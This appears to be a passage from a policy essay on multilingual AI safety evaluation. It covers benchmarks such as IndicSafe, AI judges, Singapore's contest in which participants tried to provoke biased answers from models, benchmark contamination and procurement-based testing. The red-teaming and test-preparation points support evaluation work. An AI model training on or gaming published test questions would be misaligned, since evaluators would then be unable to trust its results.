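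The network tested Telugu twice and Hindi once, although India, where most speakers of both languages live, is not a member. Researchers have also built South Asian tests outside the network. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 model outputs, a 5 per cent sample. Their guidelines mirrored the instructions given to GPT-4o, the AI judge. Agreement between the judge and the annotators averaged 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark adds local languages and local reviewers, but the reviewers applied the same definitions of safe and unsafe as the American model.

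Singapore has had much more effect on method. It wrote the annotation guides, supplied the software and led the analysis of the language tests, and its proposed SC 42 standard grew out of similar work at home. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, it also organised a contest in late 2024 in which more than 350 people from nine countries tried to provoke biased answers from four models. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cites the contest as evidence of cultural blind spots. But Singapore paid for its own engineers, so its success is a better argument for building test capacity than for travel grants.

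### AI tests and food tests

A food laboratory in Ghana can buy chocolate in a shop, measure its cadmium without asking the manufacturer and submit the results for Codex to use. Testing an AI model is similar when the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Both models in the network's second exercise had published weights. With a closed model, a tester usually depends on the developer's online service, and the developer can change the model or cut off access.

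Developers also hold data that outsiders need. In the worked example, the 95 to 5 weighting is supposed to reflect how much people use each language. The company's usage logs are the best record of this, so a delegate who thinks Swahili's real share is 15 per cent, enough to fail the model, may have no way to prove it. A rule requiring companies to disclose usage by language could matter as much as the pass mark.

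A cadmium limit can stay useful for decades because cocoa changes slowly, and a food laboratory can use the same test method for years. AI models change within months, and a published test can stop working because developers may train models on its questions, deliberately or by accident. The translated prompts from the second exercise are in a public repository, so a university in Dar es Salaam can repeat the Swahili test, but a developer can also prepare for it. A serious national testing programme therefore needs some secret questions and a budget for replacing them.

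The texts also change faster. Based on dates from Smith and Digital Policy Alert, EN 18286 went from the start of its public enquiry to adoption in less than nine months. CEN and CENELEC said JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication. Frequent revisions give latecomers another chance to influence the text, which cocoa exporters did not often get, but they also favour members who can keep the same engineers on the subject from one version to the next.

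### Test capacity, buying power and committee seats

If standards let users set the numbers, a poorer country may gain more by setting strict requirements for the systems it buys than by joining the standards committee. For example, if Kenya's health ministry wanted a chatbot for its clinics, its tender could require a failure rate below 3 per cent on 1,000 secret Swahili prompts, with a local university running the test. The ministry would then have set the metric, the method and the pass mark within months. It would also have more freedom than a regulator, because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade does not cover the specifications governments write for their own purchases.

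Evaluation need not require expensive equipment. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that a Ugandan group, Sunbird AI, had completed a speech recognition study using about 20 hours on high-end processors. South African universities assembled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and used them to test language models. They had no specific outside funding, but they relied on volunteers. A study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran its whole analysis on one ordinary graphics card. That card was in Spain, which suggests that the African hospitals lacked trained analysts and a mandate more than they lacked hardware.

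A year of Swahili test results would also help a delegate to SC 42 show, for instance, that an AI judge misses refusals. The same testing team could serve a regulator, a ministry and the government network.

But a country with local capacity can still depend on someone else. All 12 projects in the African study ran on time-limited resources. The team behind Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, tested OpenAI's models partly with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its members worked there. Even when such researchers publish freely, the company can decline to renew the credits. Adan and colleagues classified a team as partly independent at most if it controlled a test's design but not the resources to run it. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions.

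Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power. Most of the country's AI research money comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). Much of the new support is for building products. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) announced computing access for 130 African innovators working on climate, local-language voice systems and food security. JKUAT, a Kenyan university, has joined a UN-supported network for AI training and skills that opened in July 2026. A donor could reserve part of such support for testing at little extra cost.

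Buying power also has limits. Suppose making a chatbot safe in Swahili would cost its developer $2 million, and Kenya's contract is worth $500,000. The developer would probably not bid. Five countries buying together could offer $2.5 million, but their ministries would first have to agree on a test, and that kind of negotiation slows down committees. Contracts also do not affect the free chatbots people use on their phones, because no ministry buys them. And a government may want something other than safety, as an interior ministry buying facial recognition might.

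The strongest argument for a committee seat is that a standard can help countries that have neither laboratories nor large budgets. For example, one clause in an SC 42 standard could require companies to report safety results separately for every language their product officially supports. Burundi would benefit without running any tests. A delegate could propose the clause by email, without supplying data. Developers might object to the cost, but they would have to justify withholding the results from customers.

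Writing the requirement would still take someone who knows how models behave. One of the two models in the network's second exercise officially supported only English but also answered in other languages. Under a clause limited to supported languages, its maker would not have had to report results for Swahili. A delegate whose colleagues had run the test could ask for results in every language the product answers in.
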